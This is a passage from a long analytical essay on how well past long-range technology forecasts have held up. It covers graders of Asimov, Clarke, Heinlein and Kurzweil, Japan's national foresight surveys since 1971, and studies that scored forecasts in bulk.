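Arb Research, a small consultancy, did the grading in about eight weeks. Its staff collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out the fiction entirely. They searched the files for predictions, partly with software and partly by reading, and worked with contractors to score each one on four things:

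- the horizon, where they usually had to fill in the author's average because most predictions had no clear date
- whether it had turned out right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss
- whether it concerned what technology could do, or how technology would interact with the economy or culture
- its difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known, through 3 for speculation in line with a trend, to 5 for a prescient forecast with no trend to go on.

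Karnofsky's tables cover the predictions with horizons of thirty years or more. The third and fifth rows below show two further comparisons based on those tables.

| Share judged right | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions with a clear result | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| What technology could do | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Its interaction with the economy or culture | 32% | 40% | 19% |
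| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| All predictions, counting ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |

All three were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than what people would do with them. The RAND space panel had the same problem. Its engineers may have been right that a Moon base was possible, but none was built.

Asimov made some impressive forecasts in 1964. He wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and photographs as well as see the caller. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. But in 1949 he had expected robot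 explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe bets, such as that there would be no time travel.

The difficulty ratings may be unreliable. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult forecasts did slightly better than the rest of their predictions, although difficult forecasts should fail more often. With 21 and 24 cases, that could be luck. It could also be hindsight, if graders who know that a forecast came true are more likely to call it prescient.

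Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's record is quite impressive, Clarke's is solid and Heinlein's is bad, and that together they look "fine". He admits that he has no quantitative benchmark and is judging by how hard the predictions seem. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, gives Arb's similar but less positive verdict that the forecasts "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

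Karnofsky also disagrees with Muehlhauser about the lesson of Kahn and Wiener. He sees a pattern of people getting 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and sometimes presenting them with far too much confidence. In his view, the overconfidence is a separate fault, encouraged by a culture in which few people expressed uncertainty in numbers, and it doesn't show that they had nothing useful to say. This distinction is fair. A 45% hit rate can't be judged against coin tossing, because the inventions on a list don't each have even odds of appearing. Somebody who listed a hundred imaginary inventions at random would presumably get far fewer than 45 right. But somebody who predicted that a hundred trends would continue might get ninety right, and Kahn and Wiener's list has no baseline to show which comparison is fairer.

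Karnofsky also argues that current forecasts of transformative AI should be more reliable than those of the Big Three, who gave no probabilities and little reasoning. AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, trained their calibration and spent thousands of hours on the arguments. He thinks that even if these forecasters only match Asimov's record, their conclusions should be taken seriously.

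### A harsher grader

Dan Luu, who writes about computing, published a much less favourable review the same year. Like Karnofsky, Luu wanted a sample he hadn't picked himself, so he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check.

Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made too few checkable predictions to score as a percentage. The space enthusiast Gerard O'Neill, for example, wrote mostly about 2081. He also expected many space colonies by about 2010, and every forecast of his that Luu could check was wrong. Luu found the work of John Naisbitt, author of *Megatrends*, too vague to score, although its general picture of the future was better than most.

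These scores are low partly because Luu grades each prediction as written. A prediction that joins several claims with "and" counts as correct only if all of them are true, and a near miss counts as wrong. He leaves out predictions that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them wrong.

Luu argues that the poor forecasters failed because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, to subjects they understood only superficially, and because they rarely examined their past mistakes. Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), took the rise in travel speeds from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit as a sign of accelerating change. Luu notes that Toffler tended to choose trends just before they stopped. Dixon rightly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them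 by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread.

Luu contrasts these futurists with some people who did better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets. Internal memos by Microsoft executives in the 1990s described accurately and in detail how important the web would become, though they contained no dated forecasts to score. Luu attributes the success of Yegge and the Microsoft executives to deep knowledge of their field.

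That may be right, but this comparison is much weaker than the first half of his review. Luu chose these people from memory because he already thought they had been right. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, whereas Dixon and Kaku often looked further. Caplan mainly bets against other people's extravagant claims, and Luu points out that this will never produce an early forecast of a large change. None of this shows that expertise helps with forecasts forty years ahead, and RAND's engineers and physicists had plenty of it.

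Luu's objections to Karnofsky are more specific. Arb's percentages omit near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Arb also marked some passages "unambiguously right" that Luu would not call predictions. One is a question about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and others are claims that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly rounds in favor of his own argument, and that stating probabilities adds nothing unless they come from a real understanding of the subject.

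Even if every ambiguous case and near miss in the table above counts as wrong, Asimov's score drops only from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on his list. He did not regrade all their predictions, so their scores under his rules are unknown.

A trial by Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, suggests that Arb was somewhat lenient. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, had language models find the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov and score them using Arb's three grades. Of ten predictions that both had found, the model gave seven the same grade as Arb, and its grades were generally harsher. The sample is very small, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement may be lower without those adjustments.

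Arb offered to pay for corrections, and one of them shows how much judgement goes into a single grade. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net would control all aircraft through an electronic "brain". Arb graded this correct because planes have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader who would have graded it wrong objected that Heinlein clearly meant central control of every aircraft, and Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous.

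### Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil invented a reading machine for the blind and developed commercial speech recognition systems. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil also grades his own predictions. The science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a total of 94%. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from the same book. He rated 115 correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two. The 86% that his admirers often repeat comes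 from these 127 predictions.

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied predictions about AI, organised an independent check and described it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded as many as they wished on a scale from "true" to "false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded the forecasts separately. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

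| Grader | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | For 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

(For the volunteers, "right" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The rest are cases they couldn't decide. Kurzweil's "wrong" includes forecasts that he considered partly correct.)

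Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The data for 2009 are limited, because most volunteers graded only some of the statements and, by Luu's count, their grades amount to about three complete sets. But both groups put Kurzweil far below 86%. The 2019 data are better, and they show a worse record. Of all grades, 52% were a flat "false", and his hit rate at twenty years was roughly half his rate at ten. The volunteers all agreed on only five statements, which they graded false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images.

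Luu objects to how people quote the 2019 results. Armstrong's figure of 12% "true" is a share of all the individual grades, and Luu considers such totals meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He prefers to average the grades for each statement, and by that measure only 3 of the 105 statements are close enough to "true" to count.

The skipping made little difference, however. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 graded everything and only four jumped around the list, and leaving those four out didn't change the totals to two significant figures. Averaging also biases the results toward the middle of the scale. A statement that three quarters of the volunteers call true and one quarter call false averages 2 on the five-point scale, which is only "weakly true". Averaging lowers the share of "false" results too, with 32 statements, or 30%, coming out as "false" when 52% of the individual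 grades were "false". Kurzweil does poorly by either method, but the 3% is less comparable with ordinary hit rates than the 12%.

### What counts as one prediction, and what counts as true

Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his book and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. Both the count and the score depend on how the grader divides the text into predictions.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two predictions in Armstrong's list. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored one out of two. It would have scored zero as a single prediction. A stricter grader might also deny credit for the second half, since hardly anyone in 1999 expected anything else of local roads.

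Differences in how Armstrong and Luu divided the text into predictions can explain much of the gap between their scores. If a forecaster is right about 42% of separate claims, and a grader groups the claims in threes and requires all three to be true, the expected hit rate is 0.42³, or 7%. The match with Luu's actual figure for Kurzweil is partly a coincidence, because real claims in the same passage tend to succeed or fail together and Luu's list included many forecasts for 2019. But Luu did mark several forecasts wrong because only part of each was true. One says that people will use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the part about books but marked the whole prediction wrong.

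In other cases the graders agree on the facts but disagree about what the forecast meant. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computer displays built into eyeglasses would project images into the user's eyes. He counts this as correct because some such systems existed, and notes that he never said they would be common. Luu counts it as wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so the forecast must have meant more than use by a few specialists. Luu has the better argument, because on Kurzweil's reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

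Kurzweil can't use that defence when his forecast contains the word "common". He wrote that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and in 2010 he maintained that many if not most new chips were three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Rennie also complains that Kurzweil asks critics not to read him too literally and then defends himself by pointing to his exact wording.

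Some of his clearest successes were also easier to predict than they look. In 1990 he predicted that people would soon use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and information services. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a national network, to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and meet strangers. Luu makes a similar complaint about the forecasts he graded as correct, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants. These didn't depend on accelerating returns, so they are poor evidence for the theory behind the bolder forecasts.

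### The dates still to come

Kurzweil's two most famous dates are 2029, for a machine that can pass as human, and 2045, for the "singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to exceed today's human intelligence by so much that it transforms human life. As of December 2026, it is too early to score either prediction.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better now than it did in 2010, when IEEE Spectrum reviewed it. Neuroscientists and AI researchers were then objecting that nobody had the faintest idea how to build such a machine and that the schedule was highly unrealistic. Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Today's AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject and can pass as human in short written exchanges. The forecast has come true early if that is the standard, but the result is less certain if the machine has to fool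 expert questioners for hours, so a grader will again have to choose which standard to apply.

Kurzweil expected researchers to build such machines by reverse-engineering the human brain, but they did it mainly by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. Luu says that under a strict reading, a forecast that names the wrong mechanism fails even if the result arrives on time. But for someone deciding in 1999 whether to prepare for such machines by 2029, the date would have mattered much more than the mechanism.

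Kurzweil's record on biology gives less reason for confidence. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He based this on an annual gain of almost half a year at the time, but Luu finds that the gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029, so the event was further away than when he first predicted it. His date for human-level AI, by contrast, has not moved since 1999.

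His hardware forecasts have also done badly. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computing by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. His software forecasts were closer. He expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s, and in 2022 Luu still thought the technology good enough only for helping tourists get around. It now works well, about twenty years later than he predicted.

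Karnofsky expects that if AI transforms the world this century, Kurzweil will look prescient but somewhat early, and that otherwise he will look badly wrong. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 may prove partly right and partly wrong, because it combines superhuman AI with nanotechnology inside the body and greatly extended lives. The AI part is roughly on schedule, while the other two are decades behind schedule.

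## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

RAND ran its long-range panel only once, but the Japanese government adopted the method in 1971 and has repeated the exercise about every five years since. Each time, more than a thousand experts say when they expect several hundred possible developments to happen over roughly the next thirty years. Yokoo (2011) points out in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that no other country has kept up such a series without a break. Yokoo works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992. Cuhls (2016), who has studied the series from outside, also considers it unique but asks whether it is worth the huge effort.

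Because Japan repeated its surveys, readers can look up what experts said about the same development in 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, and see whether the predicted date was getting any closer.

### How the answers become a year

Committees of specialists write the topics. For the twelfth and latest survey, eight committees of about a dozen people each produced 836 of them, in fields from medicine to space. Respondents pick the topics they want to answer. According to NISTEP's *Outline of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024), they rate their own expertise, the topic's importance to Japan and Japan's international standing, and then choose two dates:

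- technical realisation, when the technology works somewhere in the world, which can mean only that laboratory researchers can see how to develop it
- social realisation, when the product or service becomes available or widespread in Japan.

For each date, respondents can answer "already realised", "by 2030", one of the five-year periods up to 2051–2055, "2056 or later", "never" or "don't know". A few weeks later, they see the group's results and answer again.

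Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) explain in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* how NISTEP turned such answers into a forecast in 2014. Respondents who expected a development to happen named a year between 2015 and 2050. NISTEP used the median of those years as the forecast and the interquartile range as the spread. Answers of "never" or "don't know" did not affect the median because they included no year. Suppose 100 people answer, 40 choose "never" or "don't know", and the median of the other 60 is 2040. The forecast is then 2040, although only about 30 of the 100 expected the development by that year. Gordon and Helmer had instead counted "never" as the latest possible answer, so doubters on the RAND panel could make a median or quartile later.

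The 2014 survey had 4,309 respondents in its first round and 1,933 in its second. Each of its 932 topics drew an average of 64 respondents in the first round and 29 in the second. About 60% rated their expertise on the topic as low, and 10 to 20% rated it as high. The second round moved the median for about three topics in ten, usually to a later year, and narrowed the spread for half of them. Some of that change came from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. NISTEP based its main analysis on the first round to keep the minority opinions that a second round tends to remove.

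Of the 931 topics with both dates, 607 had a first-round median for technical realisation of exactly 2020 or 2025. Respondents were evidently thinking in round numbers, so the forecast years are less precise than they appear.

These medians also show that respondents rarely forecast thirty years ahead in practice. Only 66 of the 931 topics had a median later than 2025, which was then eleven years away. Even for social realisation, only 44 had a median of 2035 or later. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) similarly reports that respondents expected about 90% of 702 topics to be in use in society by 2035. The Japanese record therefore mostly provides evidence about forecasts of ten to twenty years, and much less about forecasts of forty.

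### The 70% figure

In 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and classed each as "fully realised", "partially realised" or "not realised". They put about 70% in the first two groups, and supporters of the surveys often cite this figure as evidence that the method works.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey* separates full from partial realisation, using checks made about twenty years after each survey:

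| Survey | Looked ahead to | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2000 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 2005 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 2010 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2015 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2020 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting the surveys by their number of topics gives about 18% fully realised and 53% partly realised, so three quarters of the successes were partial. More topics became fully realised in later years, but the unrealised share hardly shrank.

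A topic could count as partly realised if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. The panels judged that thirteen topics from 1992 had come true more than five years early, though only partly. These included a direct interface between brain and computer (forecast for 2020), AI that mimics the brain's thought processes (2017), and an explanation of human ageing that doctors would use in anti-ageing therapy (2018). Another forecast was that human efforts, such as cleaner energy and less waste heat, would help balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016. The panels called this partly realised in 2009, while the planet was still warming, so they must have been giving credit for the efforts.

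How well calibrated the experts were also depends on whether partly realised topics count. Yokoo writes that the forecasts normally pointed 15 to 20 years ahead, so many of the forecast years had passed by the time of the twenty-year checks. If the median forecast years were well calibrated, roughly half the topics should have been realised by then. Only between 10 and 28% had been fully realised, which would make the experts far too optimistic. Including partly realised topics raises the figure to between 64 and 84%, which would make them, if anything, too cautious.

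The questions got harder, so the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that forecasters got worse. By the Institute for Future Engineering's classification, the share of topics that respondents expected to be realised soon fell from 24% in the first survey to 2% in the fifth. The share about a technology coming into wide use, rather than just being developed or put to practical use, rose from 19% to 27%. Assessors find wide use hard to judge and often rate such topics "partly" realised.

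The most serious problem is that the panels never compared the forecast years with the actual ones. Yokoo reasonably explains that it is often hard to say exactly when something was realised, but without that comparison, a technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2008 counts as much as one that arrived on time. The realisation rate would still have been 70% if every respondent had named a year at random, because it depends on which topics the committees chose and not on the dates that thousands of experts supplied.

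Topics that respondents expected early were generally realised more often than topics they expected late, which suggests that the forecast dates had some predictive value. A proper test would compare the median dates with a simple baseline, such as dating every topic fifteen years ahead, but nobody has published such a test for the whole series.

The 70% figure also has no baseline. Committees choose topics they consider important and feasible, and people are already working on many of them. An outsider who predicted that every item on such a list would exist in some form after twenty years might also be right about 70% of the time.

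### A second check

NISTEP later commissioned another check. The official report, *Evaluation of Long-Term Perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023), covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey (2001), 384 that appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had found unrealised. About 70% were fully or partly realised, almost the same as before.

The assessors documented their decisions more thoroughly this time. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022) describes how staff first searched for press releases and news reports about each topic. They sent the cases they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists with experience of earlier surveys then reviewed the results.

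This procedure may have raised the rate, because the cases sent to the network were mainly those first marked "unrealised" or "unclear". Topics that had failed at first were therefore more likely to be reassessed than those that had passed. The assessors could also choose "partly realised" for a topic that was unclearly defined but had happened to some degree, so vague wording could help a forecast pass. The 147 topics left over from the fifth survey tended to lower the rate, because they had already failed once.

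### Results by field

Counting partly realised forecasts, the first five surveys did best in medicine, life science, the environment and safety. Computing and communications had a high share of fully realised forecasts, while transport and energy did badly. Albright also found that computing forecasts did well when he checked Kahn and Wiener's list.

Some of the computing forecasts were very good. In 1971, respondents expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992, respondents expected people to be searching electronic libraries of books, pictures and films by 2005. Together, the topics describe much of what people do with the internet, although none of them used that word.

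Life science also had more topics realised early than energy did. In 1992, respondents gave 46 life science topics a date after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised ahead of their dates. Yokoo suspects that experts assume biology takes a long time and so miss sudden breakthroughs. That may be true, but the "partly realised" category is so broad that it is hard to know how many of the 29 were breakthroughs.

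The panels also recorded why topics failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall and explained more than three quarters of the failures in medicine. One of these was an HIV vaccine, which respondents had expected by 2003. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. Disposal of high-level nuclear waste, forecast for 2009, failed for social reasons, as did a forecast that Japanese hospitals would perform nearly as many organ transplants as those in Europe and the United States.

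Communications forecasts often failed because a better technology emerged. In 1992, respondents expected a global network using ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The panels blamed low demand for the failure of newspapers broadcast by satellite or from ground stations, although many people now read the news on a screen.

Forecasts for solar cells had a similar problem. Respondents to the 1987 survey expected large cells made of amorphous silicon to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1998, and respondents in 1992 expected this by 2004. No one has made such cells, so the forecasts were wrong if read strictly, although ordinary panels made of crystalline silicon now exceed 20%. By 2009 NISTEP had stopped specifying the material.

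### Cancer and cloning

A treatment to stop cancer from spreading through the body has appeared in survey after survey, and each time respondents have predicted a later date for it.

| Survey | Forecast year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 for a drug, 2032 for general use | 14 and 23 |

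(The surveys from 1982 to 1992 have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.)

In the 15 years from 1977 to 1992, the forecast date for a treatment to prevent cancer from spreading became 14 to 18 years later, so the experts of 1992 thought the treatment was about as far away as the experts of 1977 had. The forecast date of 2023 has also passed. Doctors can reduce the risk of spread for some cancers but have no general way to prevent it.

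A receding date isn't proof of bad forecasting. If a breakthrough has the same chance of happening every year, the median date stays equally far away until the breakthrough comes. A median 16 years ahead implies a yearly chance of about 4.2%, and at that rate the probability of no success in the 32 years from 1977 to 2009 is 25%. If the forecasters made a mistake, it was to treat the problem as a project that would be finished in about 16 years. A reader who saw the date recede in three consecutive surveys had good reason to stop treating it as a schedule.

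By contrast, experts' forecast for cloning was too late. In the 1997 survey, they expected scientists to clone livestock from a body cell by 2015. They answered after Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell, was born in July 1996, but just before researchers in Scotland announced her birth in February 1997.

The experts of 1971 had done much better. They expected scientists to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from cultured body cells by 2000. That forecast missed Dolly by about four years, while the newer one missed by nearly twenty, even though it was made 26 years later with far more biology to draw on. The comparison isn't exact, since the older forecast concerned laboratory animals and the newer one livestock.

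Yokoo blames the median, which hides the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Yokoo and Koshiba give another example. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, a survey response hinted that such materials might come early, but the combined result did not reflect this. This is a weakness of the method, but publishing every minority opinion would fix it only if readers could tell the prescient ones from the many that turn out wrong.

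### Forecasts now running

The 2019 survey drew 6,697 people in its first round and 5,352 in its second. Its forecasts include:

| Topic | Technical realisation | Social realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Farm robots that replace people | 2026 | 2029 |
| Electric car batteries that are cheap and never need replacing | 2029 | 2032 |
| Batteries storing at least 1 kWh per kilogram | 2030 | 2032 |
| Treatment that changes the course of diseases such as Alzheimer's, given before symptoms appear | 2032 | 2035 |

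The gaps between the two dates look much too short. They range from one to four years among the topics that NISTEP highlights as most important or as Japanese strengths, whereas Gross and colleagues found a median of 32 years. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the Japanese topics improve existing products and social realisation can mean that a product is merely available. Even so, the forecasts would require a new Alzheimer's treatment to pass clinical trials, win approval and reach patients within three years of being technically ready.

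NISTEP collected answers for the twelfth survey in 2024 and published the results in 2025. *Scenario Survey of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi, 2025) gives dates for eight of the more social topics. Respondents expect that by 2037 technology will record a person's sensations and state of mind and share them live with others, that by 2041 there will be a new form of social security similar to a universal basic income, and that by 2043 there will be an international agreement on the well-being of other species.

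In the most radical of the eight topics, the median respondent expects AI and robots to have created new jobs, diversified working patterns and halved average working hours in Japan by 2038. Halving working hours took more than a century in western Europe, so doing it in fourteen years would be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, at several times the speed. But the topic combines three claims that differ greatly in difficulty. If AI creates some new jobs and hours barely fall, an assessor in the 2040s could still mark the topic "partly realised".

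Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), two NISTEP researchers, searched the whole series for AI in a paper presented that November, *Trends in Science and Technology Foresight on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*. They found 122 topics that used the term:

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

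The number of AI topics follows the booms in AI research, with a delay because committees choose topics a few years before publication. The 2010 survey had none, just before neural networks began the advance that led to today's systems. A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, but a reader looking for official expert opinion on AI in 2010 would have found very little. Committees choose topics that interest them at the time, and experts can only give dates for the technologies listed.

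The survey topics have also changed. Those from the 1980s and 1990s include computer chips joined to living cells, a workstation that does a secretary's job and a home AI that advises parents and children. The 2025 list includes AI for diagnosing patients, designing drugs and finding new materials. It also includes general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, and measures to prepare for a "singularity" in which AI surpasses people.

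Respondents gave those last two topics importance scores of 79 and 78 out of 100, below AI that stops the spread of false information, at 85. The highest scores in the whole survey went to more immediate concerns. Koiwai (2026), a science journalist, reports that recycling materials in battery manufacturing came first with 1.95 out of 2, followed by managing urban floods and detecting when a river embankment is about to fail. These ratings can change quickly with events. The score for a lightweight sensor that detects infections rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2021, during the pandemic. On the same scale, general-purpose AI that outperforms experts scored about 1.2.

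## Studies that scored long-range forecasts in bulk

The Japanese assessors checked thousands of forecasts but never compared the predicted years with the actual ones. Researchers at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, made that comparison in 2011 when they analysed 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon. Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. Forecasts made with quantitative information were more accurate than the rest, and forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether these findings held outside technology, so it commissioned the same team to check at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The team reported its results in Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*.

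### Four hundred old forecasts

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including RAND's 1964 study, Kahn and Wiener's book and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team dropped one that only quoted other people's forecasts and extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16. They could establish the outcomes of 435 of these, and removed 12 extreme misses before running their statistical tests.

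A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be up to three years early or late. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 7 | 100% |
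| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of existing sources | 8 | 13% |

Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from the RAND panel, and all 37 qualitative trend forecasts come from a single NASA report, so this is largely a comparison of documents rather than methods. The subjects also differed, since NASA's engineers were extrapolating the performance of space hardware, while RAND's panelists were predicting when developments like weather control would arrive. Even within quantitative trend analysis, the success rate ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for another NASA report.

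The RAND panel's low score also depends on the scoring rule. Gordon's own review of the same study implied a hit rate of 72%, but he ignored the dates. Mullins counted a forecast as a failure if the event came too early or too late. Of the 58 expert forecasts that remained after excluding the extreme misses, 19 came true at some point, on average about six years earlier than predicted, and 39 had not come true.

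Economic forecasts did worst, with 18% successful, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. The horizon seemed to make no difference to the success rate, which was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for anything longer. But the tolerance grew with the horizon, so equal success rates mean larger errors in the longer forecasts. A thirty-year forecast could be nine years out in either direction and still count as a success.

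Mullins also reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That finding covers only the 236 events that happened. It leaves out 187 forecasts that were still unrealised and so had no actual date to compare. Forecasting an invention that never arrives is an extreme case of forecasting one too early, but not all of the 187 show optimism, because some were figures for population or output rather than inventions.

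### How often would a guesser succeed?

To judge whether a 35% success rate is good, Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins assumed that a guess was equally likely to fall on any year from 1 to 36 years ahead, and that the event would happen at some point within 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest error (23 years). The average guess is 18.5 years ahead, and a margin of 30% on either side gives a window of about 11 years, or 12 counting the target year. That is about a fifth of the 59 years, close to Mullins's figure.

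Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds both this null model and the one in Fye and colleagues' study unconvincing. He doesn't go through the assumptions, but his contrast with Tetlock's experiments suggests he objects because the date of an invention has no fixed list of possible answers. If the span were 100 years instead of 59, the guesser's success rate would be about 12%, and the forecasts give no basis for deciding which span is right. The model also assumes that every event will happen eventually, so it overestimates the chance of guessing correctly about weather control. For other forecasts, such as when world population would pass six billion, it underestimates that chance, because anyone with an almanac could have done better than picking a random date.

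Even if guessing would succeed 21% of the time, the study's results don't support its main claim that all seven methods beat a guess. Mullins tested whether each method did significantly *worse* than 21%, found that none did, and concluded that all did better. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed data, a shortfall that could be due to bad luck. The claim does hold for trend analysis, models and scenarios. If forecasts are independent, a method with a true success rate of 21% would have less than a 1% chance of doing as well as any one of these three did.

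### Military technology

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable result in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They took forecasts from the 1990s of the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020, from drones and missiles to electronic warfare, and asked experts to assess them. The average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as guns. Albright and the Japanese panels had found a similar advantage for computing.

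The 0.76 averages experts' ratings of how accurate each statement was, so it isn't comparable with Mullins's 35%. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or remained promising twenty years later. "Remained promising" is a generous standard, since fusion power would have met it in every decade since the 1950s. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, have in mind a laboratory deciding what to work on, and the standard may be right for that use. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know what will exist by a given date. Muehlhauser lists this study among those that suffer from many of the obstacles he describes.

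### Probabilities for bombs and borders

Unlike these studies, Tetlock's research on political experts scored probabilities. Most of his questions looked one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked some people about the next 25 years. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

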